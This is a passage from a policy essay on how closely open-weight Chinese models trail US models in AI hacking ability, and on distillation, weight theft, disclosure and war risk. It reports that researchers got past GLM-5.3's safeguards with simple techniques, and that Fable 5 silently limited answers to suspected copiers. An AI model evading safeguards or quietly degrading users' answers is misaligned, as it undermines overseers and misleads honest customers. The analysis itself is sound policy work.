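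Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) both examine GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. The newest result, from 8 December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which covers a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI.

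| Source | Models compared | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, since 2023 | General | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed, since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
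| AISI | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 | Long simulated attacks | 5 months |

For CAISI's results and the Kimi result, the lag is the time between the releases of models with similar scores. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but didn't publish its weights until November, so using the October date would make the lag four months.

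The estimates differ mainly because a model can be good at one part of hacking and poor at another. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, beating Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But it scored 54.4% on a test of building exploits, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, Baptista and Chen report. The first test alone would suggest that the lead had disappeared.

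Developers also choose which results to publish. When Moonshot announced the earlier Kimi K3 in July, it listed 35 benchmarks. Kimi beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). A week later, British and American government testers scored it 32.2% overall for hacking, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks that required taking full control of the target, the hardest part of building exploits. NIST found that the best models succeeded on 20 on average.

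A third difficulty is that the leading models improve in jumps. In July AISI warned that its four-month figure did not predict whether open-weight models would match the big advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By December one open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had matched those advances. In a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to show that either is better. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). The network had no human defenders, and neither model broke into Zero Energy, a harder network that OpenAI's newest models had taken over.

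A lag of a few months matters a lot when models improve this fast. In February AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks about a third to half as long. The lag can therefore stay the same while the tools available to every criminal get much better, and AISI thinks this is roughly what has happened since July.

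All these figures describe models that companies have released. An intelligence service with a stronger model, built or stolen, would have no reason to submit it for testing, so the American lead over foreign governments could be shorter than the table suggests.

### Rivals that build their own

OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview in less than a month. By the end of April, GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs, one fewer than Mythos Preview, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was shrinking faster than expected. This was less serious than it sounds, because defenders lose their head start when a comparable model reaches people nobody is monitoring, and OpenAI also restricts what its customers can do.

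Anthropic thinks that happened in August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. It then delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past those safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They write that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

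Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which benefits if customers think an unrestricted competitor is dangerous. Barry's index is also less alarming. If GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind when it came out in August, it was about as good as the best models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model, but it was still behind the leaders (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). GLM-5.3 was probably close enough to Mythos Preview to help attackers a great deal, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model with good independent evidence of matching a Mythos model.

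The main obstacle to building such a model is computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China, partly because of American controls on chip exports. Given these differences, it is surprising that Chinese companies are only months behind.

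The need for computing power does much less to limit people who use a finished model. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, compared with roughly $85 with the Claude models it also used. The need for skill is a better barrier for now, because an attacker still has to choose a target, get into its network, avoid its security staff and profit from the break-in. AISI's simulations leave out most of this. But models are taking over more of the work, so a shortage of expert criminals will protect hospitals less each year.

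### How much do Chinese companies owe to distillation?

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers, is much cheaper than having the model discover solutions by trial and error. Companies often distill their own large models to make small ones that are nearly as good. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of breaking American companies' terms of use on a huge scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*). The agencies say the six have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but call it the "core"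 of the companies' strategy and say it made development much faster and cheaper.

In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. But the agencies object to how the companies got the answers, not to the technique itself. According to Reuters, an unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

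There is some evidence that distillation has limits for hacking. The Decoder notes that Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so a competitor that collects Claude's answers would get few examples of exploits. This could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but failed all 41 of the hardest exploit tasks. Distillation may still have helped indirectly, because hacking skill builds on coding and reasoning, and Claude routinely answers questions about both.

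Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes an April White House memorandum's claim that models made by unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic argues that this is no longer consistently true, giving the cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.1 as an example, and Lebovic's view has held up better than the memorandum's. A model that only imitates another tends to inherit its limits, but a developer can then train it in other ways, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3's practice sessions. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks even though the public could not get Mythos 5's uncensored answers.

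Stopping unauthorised distillation would therefore probably lengthen the American lead without making it permanent. Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the crackdown and the chip shortage could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. But countermeasures can also harm honest customers, who may get worse answers without knowing it. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Anthropic apologised in June because Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to copy it.

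### Stolen weights and unauthorised users

Theft of the weights would end a lead immediately, at least for the thief, who would need only enough computers to run the model.

RAND, an American research institute, proposed a scale for judging how well a company protects its weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues describe five security levels according to whom the company could probably keep out:

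- **Level 1:** amateurs.
- **Level 2:** professional hackers who put moderate effort into a target.
- **Level 3:** criminal gangs and insiders.
- **Level 4:** routine operations by the most capable state hackers.
- **Level 5:** those same hackers when the theft is a top priority for their government.

Nevo and colleagues judged that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Higher levels also slow a company's own work, because fewer employees and machines can access the weights.

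How long a lead lasts therefore depends on the opponent. A company at level 3 has a good chance of keeping its model from a ransomware gang until a comparable model is free to download. If a major government badly wants the weights, the company should not count on keeping its lead for even a few months. A government that stole the weights would probably keep quiet, so the company might go on restricting customer access to protect a lead it no longer had.

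Unauthorised use of a restricted service is a smaller loss, because the company can close the account once it notices. Until then, the intruder can use the newest model with no lag. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that such access and the bypassing of safeguards in public models led the White House to change course in June.

### What does a two-month delay cost?

Suppose a developer gives its first partners a new model on 1 January, and attackers get an equally good one on 1 July. A hospital group needs four months to find the flaws in its systems and install the fixes. Assume for now that attackers can't use any of these flaws before July and can use all of them from then on.

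If the hospitals get access on 1 January, they finish on 1 May, with two months to spare. If they get it on 1 March, they finish on 1 July, just in time, and a faulty patch that takes an extra week to replace would leave them exposed for a week. The number of months they are exposed is the delay plus the installation time, minus the lead, or zero if that is negative. With a four-month lead, at the low end of AISI's range, the same two-month delay would leave them exposed for two months.

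Most organisations do not find all their flaws at once. Suppose instead that the manufacturer of the X-ray program finds one flaw at the start of each month for six months, and that each fix takes four months to reach the hospitals. The last column of the table gives the sum of the time each flaw stays open after attackers get their model on 1 July.

| Manufacturer gets access | Flaws fixed by 1 July | Total exposure after 1 July |
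|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 3 of 6 | 6 months |
| 1 March | 1 of 6 | 15 months |
| 1 July | 0 of 6 | 39 months |

Compared with waiting until July, access on 1 January avoids 33 months of exposure and access on 1 March avoids 24, so about 73% of the benefit remains after the two-month delay. But the delay cuts the number of flaws fixed in time by two thirds. That drop is more worrying for a hospital than the added months of exposure, because an intruder may need only one open flaw.

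Attackers do not have to wait until July, because they can also work backwards from a published fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of Firefox had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 of computing per version.

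If a hospital takes three months to install a published fix, it may be exposed for those three months no matter when the manufacturer got access to Mythos. Earlier access makes this period start sooner but does not shorten it. Installing fixes in one month would shorten it by two months, so money for testing and installing them may protect the hospital more than earlier access to Mythos would.

### Arm defenders quickly, or hold back?

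The Council on Foreign Relations article, which favours wide access for defenders, also calls for faster patching and for government funding, since AI companies that go public may be less willing to subsidise access. The calculation supports the case for speed, because the 18 days of export controls in June took up about a tenth of a six-month lead. The delay was even worse for the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission confirmed the agency's access to Mythos 5 only after Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, and about two months before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. An organisation that then needed four months to install fixes would have finished after both releases.

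The argument for holding back is that wider access could shorten the lead, because there would be more accounts to steal and more answers to copy. In the example, giving the hospitals access two months earlier helps them as long as it shortens the lead by less than two months. If wider access cut the lead from six months to three, even hospitals that started on 1 January would be exposed for a month. Organisations that already have the model gain little from wider access and bear some of the risk, so they have a reason to prefer that access stay limited.

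Nobody has measured how much wider access would shorten the lead, but the effect probably depends on what the model is allowed to do. Chinese models have been furthest behind at building exploits, which is also what American companies block most. This suggests the blocks help, although exploits are also harder to build. A tool that finds flaws and suggests patches gives away less, and Chinese companies can already do much of that work. The best policy is probably to offer such tools widely and early, while limiting exploit-writing to a smaller group.

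Governments can no longer keep attackers from getting the cyber abilities that leading models had last spring, but they can still restrict the newest ones, since AISI has not reported any open-weight model that can take over Zero Energy. Some people think it is already too late for restrictions. Lawfare, for example, interprets a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as an admission that governments can no longer keep AI cyber abilities from attackers, and agrees.

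The spread of open-weight models also helps some defenders. Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, and its model was the first good one available to many of those Anthropic and OpenAI had left out. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face has expert engineers who could use the model the same day, so its experience is weak evidence of how a hospital that needs four months would fare.

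Each new American model starts a new lead. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so if the gap stays at four to seven months, an equally capable open-weight model will appear between January and April 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match today's leading models in 2027. If Ahmed's estimate of nine months is right, defenders have until June. A hospital that starts work in December and needs four months will finish in April.

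## Does unequal possession make conflict more likely?

Unequal access to models such as Mythos probably makes rival governments spy more, trust each other less and race to catch up. The evidence that it makes war more likely is much weaker. Chinese officials clearly know and worry about the American lead, but a country a few months behind usually has more to gain from catching up than from attacking, and states have seldom answered cyber operations with force. The more serious danger may come from the leading country, if its government becomes too confident in its tools.

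### The argument, step by step

The argument that unequal possession leads to conflict has four premises:

1. One country gains a large advantage in breaking into its rival's computers.
2. The rival knows about the advantage.
3. The rival expects the advantage to change the outcome of disputes it cares about, for example over territory or trade.
4. The rival would do better by acting before the advantage arrives, or while it lasts, than by waiting.

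"Acting" could mean stealing the model's weights, sabotaging a data centre or starting a war. The argument is more plausible for theft than for war.

There is good evidence that the United States has an advantage, although the best Chinese open-weight model is only about five months behind Mythos 5. The evidence that China knows about this advantage is even stronger, because Chinese officials have discussed it in public.

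### What Chinese officials have said

In an article published on 13 September in the journal of China's internet regulator, Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. According to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, Chen complained that some countries and organisations could now find vulnerabilities in large numbers and link them into attacks automatically, and that this endangered China's critical infrastructure. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

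Chen also had political reasons to stress the danger. He criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and China promotes its own open-weight models as the alternative. But there are other signs of real worry. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials privately feared Mythos could become an offensive weapon. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-linked research body, had warned in June that the breakthrough might intensify geopolitical competition (Li, 2026, *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*). Also in June, Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese security company 360 and was promoting its product, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said China needed its own system, according to Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026).

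China and the United States distrust each other over AI. *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July Beijing called Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, a security back door, while committees of the US House of Representatives were investigating American companies that used Chinese models. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world and called for continued limits on chip sales. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). President Trump's view was that "whoever wins AI, wins".

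The Chinese speakers wanted Chinese tools, tighter risk management or international cooperation, and none called for an attack. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who thought both governments were coming to share an understanding of the dangers but said China feared "security" might become an excuse to restrict its technology. These statements are good evidence that China knows about the American advantage and dislikes it, but not that its leaders see any benefit in striking first.

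### Why defence can look like attack

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, examined how the steps one state takes to protect itself can make other states less safe. The others then arm themselves too, and everyone may end up worse off even if no state wants a fight. Jervis argued that the severity of this security dilemma depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much effort attack takes compared with defence, and on whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, threatens neighbours much less than a tank division does because it can't cross a border. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and the two kinds of preparation look alike.

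Models like Mythos make preparations for attack and defense look alike. A manufacturer who will fix the missing length check in the hospital's X-ray program and a spy who will exploit it can both find it with the same search, and a foreign government cannot see which of them ran the search.

Ben Buchanan's book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* explains why the problem is especially bad in computer networks. A government that wants to stop foreign hackers often breaks into their networks to learn what tools they use and whom they plan to attack. A government preparing an attack also breaks in early, because finding a way in and learning how the network works takes time. If Chinese engineers discover American code on a military server, they can't be sure why it is there, and the Americans could later decide to use it for something else. An analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center also warns that an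 adversary can easily mistake defensive intelligence gathering for offence, and that giving priority to offensive operations can make adversaries more willing to take offensive action.

AI could make such discoveries more common by making intrusions easier. But some uses of these models shouldn't worry anyone. When Apple uses Mythos to repair its own code, it doesn't enter anyone else's network, and iPhone users in Shanghai get the patch too. The NSA's reported use of Mythos in offensive operations gives China much better reason to worry.

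### Does automated search favour attackers?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show that better tools can favour attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a country's systems contain N vulnerabilities. An attacker searches hard enough to find A of them, and the defender hard enough to find D. If the two searches are independent and neither A nor D is larger than N, the attacker can expect to end up with this many zero-days:

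A × (N − D) / N

The fraction (N − D) / N is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. With 10 vulnerabilities and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Zero-days for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search only a little for software flaws, they mostly find different ones, so extra effort helps the attacker. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker has few left to use.

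The formula can also show the effect of unequal models. For example, two countries might each have 10 flaws in their systems. If the leader's model finds 8 of the 10 flaws in either country's systems and the follower's model finds 2, the leader can expect to have 6.4 zero-days to use against the follower, and the follower can expect 0.4 to use against the leader. If the follower catches up, each can expect 1.6. Catching up therefore cuts the follower's exposure by three quarters without attacking anyone, which gives it a strong reason to build, copy or steal a comparable model.

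The calculation assumes that the two countries use different software. If both run the same program, an American patch also fixes the flaw in China, and the United States could keep its advantage only by leaving its own hospitals exposed. The imbalance is therefore greatest in software that only one side uses. AFP reported that a small team in California said it had used AI to build a worm, or self-spreading program, that could have compromised millions of accounts on the Chinese app WeChat.

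Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that programmers add no new flaws, but in practice defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find many of the same flaws, which would help defenders. But in the formula, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, whereas a hospital may take months to install the fix. The period that favours attackers could therefore last longer than it does in the table.

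Researchers disagree about whether attackers or defenders benefit more today. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that attackers do, because they no longer need as many scarce experts and can choose the weakest point, while defenders have to protect everything. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a similar argument about organisations that are slow to adopt new technology. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* argues that attackers have had the advantage for decades, but that measures protecting many organisations at once could reverse it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments for each side, lists 44 ways AI might affect the balance, and concludes that no single answer covers them all.

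The Belfer Center analysis helps resolve this disagreement by arguing that the balance between offense and defense is only meaningful for a specific operation and goal, between specific adversaries. AI is probably making it easier for a criminal to attack a hospital that patches slowly. Much less is known about a foreign military attacking a network with full-time defenders, because Britain's tests had no security staff watching. Martin says that vulnerability reports have reached record levels since June, but that nobody has yet observed a proportionate rise in attacks.

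### When would the weaker country attack first?

War is expensive, so two rational governments should normally prefer a deal that gives each side roughly what it could expect from fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why they may still fail to agree. One reason is that a country about to become stronger can't convincingly promise not to demand more later, so its rival may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. In Fearon's account, the rival fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, not an invasion.

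Suppose country A is about to gain a hacking advantage over country B, and the two disagree about who should control a shipping route. Controlling all of it is worth 1 unit a year. Fearon's condition uses four quantities:

- **p₁** is A's chance of winning a war this year.
- **p₂** is A's chance of winning a war from next year onwards.
- **δ** (delta) is how much a government values next year's benefits compared with this year's. If δ is 0.9, a benefit next year is worth 90% as much as the same benefit now.
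- **c** is what a war would cost B, in the same units as the shipping route.

B attacks this year if:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Let p₁ be 0.5, δ be 0.9 and c be 2. If the hacking advantage will raise A's chance of winning to 0.6, the left side is 0.54 − 0.5 = 0.04 and the right side is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, so B attacks. If the advantage will raise A's chance only to 0.55, the left side is −0.005, so B does not attack.

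The first result holds because B expects more from attacking now than from waiting. Controlling the whole route permanently is worth 10 units today. If B attacks now, it has a 50% chance of winning those 10 units and loses 2 to the war either way, for an average gain of 3. If B waits, the most A can offer it this year is the whole route, worth 1. From next year, A can demand 80% of the route, because B would then have only a 40% chance of winning a war and would do no better by fighting. B's remaining 20% is worth 1.8 units today, so waiting gives it at most 2.8.

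AI hacking tools fit this model poorly because hacking is unlikely to raise a country's chance of winning a war by ten percentage points. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disrupted the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's forces used, but Russia still failed to take Kyiv.

The advantage may also be too short to give B a reason to attack. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.6 next year and return to 0.5 the year after. Even if A takes the whole route next year, B can expect 30% of it in every later year. If A lets B have the whole route this year, waiting is worth about 3.4 units to B, more than the 3 it would get from attacking. A five-month lead would give B even less reason to attack.

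American companies could keep renewing their lead with new models, but a steady gap is not enough to cause an attack in Fearon's model. The weaker side attacks only when the gap is about to widen sharply. Powell (2006) found that preventive war and attacks that exploit a first-strike advantage share the same basic mechanism, in which power shifts so far and so quickly that the two sides can't agree on terms that will last.

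*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Superintelligence would shift power much more than Mythos has, but a government might see a powerful hacking model as a sign that its rival was close to building it. The government might then act against the rival's whole AI programme for reasons that had little to do with hacking.

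Fearon himself doubted that fear of a stronger rival often causes war by itself. In 1914, the growth of Russia's army made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but they seem to have hoped Russia would back down. The argument is therefore weakest in its premise that a country would gain by attacking early, at least when the lead is in hacking alone.

A government may also be tempted to strike first because an exploit works only until the other side patches the flaw. In Fearon's model, no peaceful settlement can hold if striking first raises a country's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, measured as shares of what they are fighting over. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning if it strikes first and a 45% chance if B does, a difference of 15 percentage points. A settlement can hold if each side would lose 10% by fighting, because the combined loss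 would be 20%, but not if each would lose only 5%. Fearon thought such extreme cases were rare. He found that leaders did not reason this way even in 1914, and that a first-strike advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle.

### Secret advantages make poor threats

An advantage can change the outcome of a dispute only if the other side believes in it. Fearon gives the example of Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were sure that their army would win and refused to compromise. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately, partly because its spies had given it a clear picture of Russian weaknesses. But Japan could not convince Russia by announcing these odds, because the Russians would not have believed them, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped Russia defeat it.

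A government that has found a zero-day in its rival's power grid faces the same difficulty. The rival will patch the flaw if the government describes it, and may suspect a bluff if the government only hints at it. Zero-days are therefore more useful for spying and surprise than for winning concessions, which weakens the premise that a hacking advantage changes what a rival has to give up. But the secrecy creates another danger, because leaders who can't see an opponent's strength may push a dispute too far, as Russia's did.

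AI models are partly an exception. Britain's AI Security Institute published tests showing how well GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a simulated network, and the results revealed no flaw in any real network. A Chinese official can use such results to estimate American skill, but not to find out which Chinese systems American spies have already entered.

### How often have cyber operations led to force?

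Past cyber operations are somewhat reassuring. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of active rival states engaged in cyber conflict from 2001 to 2011, and that the incidents were limited in scale and frequency. They must have missed many secret operations, but a military attack in response to one would have been harder to miss.

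A survey experiment suggests one reason for the restraint. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks carried out by different means. People were less willing to support retaliation with force after a cyberattack, even when they considered its effects as serious as those of other attacks. A president who wants to avoid a war would find it easier to hold back if voters felt this way.

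The most worrying evidence comes from *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), in which Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer describe a wargame with 580 players. Teams managed a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. The researchers varied whether a team had an exploit against the other side's nuclear command system (the network leaders use to control their weapons) and whether the team's own system had a vulnerability. Fear of a vulnerability did not push players into using nuclear weapons first, though it encouraged some to automate decisions or delegate them in advance. The larger danger came from teams with an exploit, whose confidence in it encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the other side's nuclear forces.

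Players in a wargame know that nobody will die, so they may take risks that real leaders would not, but the result still challenges the usual argument that the weaker side acts out of fear. If an American president believed that an AI model had found a way to disable China's missiles, the belief could be dangerous even if it was wrong. Mythos's reported success against classified US systems does not show that it could break into a nuclear command system, but it gives leaders in both countries reason to wonder whether it could.

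The AI-assisted operations reported in 2026 mostly look like ordinary espionage. Anthropic found that hackers linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service had used Claude in a campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the hackers broke into hotel Wi-Fi providers and redirected travellers to computers they controlled. Leaked documents described by Recorded Future News are more troubling because they appear to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure. A neighbour that discovered such a rehearsal would have good reason to prepare a response, even if no attack had taken place.

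### One careful holder or many?

Some people think the world is safer if one cautious country stays well ahead. The Financial Times opinion article *China's own Mythos is coming* argues that the security of America and its allies depends on making the US lead over China as large as possible. If fewer governments could write exploits at scale, there would also be fewer chances for an operation to go wrong.

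Equal possession is also hard to confine to governments. If China catches up by publishing a model's weights, criminals get the model as well. Small groups can already do a lot with the models available. Anthropic reported in September that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product, and that two of the group's operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* points out that fear of retaliation, rather than lack of ability, may be what holds some attackers back. A ransomware gang that can hide, or that lives where the police leave it alone, has much less to lose from retaliation than a government does, so a better model may change its behaviour more.

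Relying on one careful holder requires its rivals to trust it. Chinese officials cannot check how the NSA uses Mythos, and the reports of offensive use give them little reason to assume restraint. The wargame also suggests that having an exploit the other side lacks can make people less careful. In the example with 10 flaws, the follower faced 6.4 zero-days while it was behind and 1.6 after it caught up. Few governments would accept the larger number just because another country promised restraint.

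Some of the gap could close without giving anyone a tool for writing exploits. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive attack by limiting its new strength. In older European politics, for example, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains. American companies already do something similar when they publish patches for software that China also uses. Those patches will not protect WeChat, so China will have to find WeChat's flaws on its own or accept help from people it has little reason to trust.

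## Who decides what happens to the flaws that are found?

The person who finds an ordinary software flaw and the product's maker usually decide when to fix it and when to tell the public. Governments now claim a larger role in these decisions. China makes companies report flaws to the state within 48 hours, the European Union requires reports of flaws that attackers are already using, and American agencies may keep secret some of the flaws they find and use them to spy. In December 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, the US government helped decide what to tell the rest of the world.

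### Why a list of flaws is worth stealing

Finding flaws takes a good model and a lot of computing, but exploiting flaws from a list takes much less. A thief who copies the report on the hospital's X-ray program learns which check is missing and probably gets a sample image that crashes the server. He still has to write the exploit, but a weaker model can help, as GLM-5.3 did with the Firefox fixes. A good bug report also makes a flaw easier to understand than a fix does. The list is only a few pages long, so it is easier to smuggle out of a company than a model's weights.

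The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret and built an exploit for it, called EternalBlue. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the exploit and published it in April 2017, so other attackers could use it without finding the flaw themselves. A month later, the WannaCry worm used it to spread around the world. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but the infected hospitals had not installed it.

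AI could make such lists much longer. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Each partner can keep its own findings, so a thief may not find them all in one place, but many more organisations now have findings worth stealing.

### From report to repair

Say a tester at a security firm finds the missing length check on 1 March. She writes privately to the manufacturer, whose engineers reproduce the crash. The manufacturer then reserves a CVE identifier, a number in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The entry has no details yet, but the number will later let the tester, the manufacturer and every hospital confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. On 1 May the engineers finish the patch, and the manufacturer releases it and fills in the catalogue entry. The tester can now publish her account. The hospital installs the patch on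 1 August.

Until May, the tester and the manufacturer control who knows about the flaw. If the manufacturer ignores her, she can publish when her deadline runs out, often after 90 days, and most of her influence comes from that threat. After the patch comes out, neither can do much about the hospital's three-month delay in installing it, during which attackers can study the patch.

Shared code makes this harder. The manufacturer may have taken its image reader from a free library that forty other companies also use. Someone has to warn all forty before the flaw becomes public, and any of them could leak it. The person who must write the patch may be a volunteer who maintains the library alone.

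### More reports than repairs

As of April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview. Glasswing's partners later counted 10,000 flaws. These figures show that discovery had moved well ahead of repair, but they don't give a repair rate for the project, because they cover different flaws and many maintainers had barely had time to reply by April.

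Deadlines can make this worse for volunteers. Anthropic publishes a flaw's details after at most 135 days, or about 19 weeks, in which a maintainer who can fix five flaws a week will fix about 96. If Anthropic reported 200 at once and kept strictly to its deadline, it would publish about 104 that still had no patch. The deadline is meant to pressure companies that would rather do nothing, and it works badly on someone who is already working as fast as they can. Anthropic could send the reports in smaller batches, but it would then hold a longer list of secret flaws. Sending a tested patch with each report eases this trade-off, though the maintainer still has to check the patch.

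The system came under public strain in October 2026. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. They reported the flaws, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). But word of the flaws leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes fears that attackers using AI would exploit them before the fixes were in place, and reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

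By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The break-ins show that working exploits existed within days. The quick response may have prevented much worse attacks, or attackers may have been slower than people feared.

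A few years ago, an attacker who heard a rumour that PHP had a serious flaw still had to read an enormous amount of code to find it. Now the attacker can have a model search the code, so even the name of the affected product is worth keeping secret.

### What governments require

| Rule | Who has to report | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
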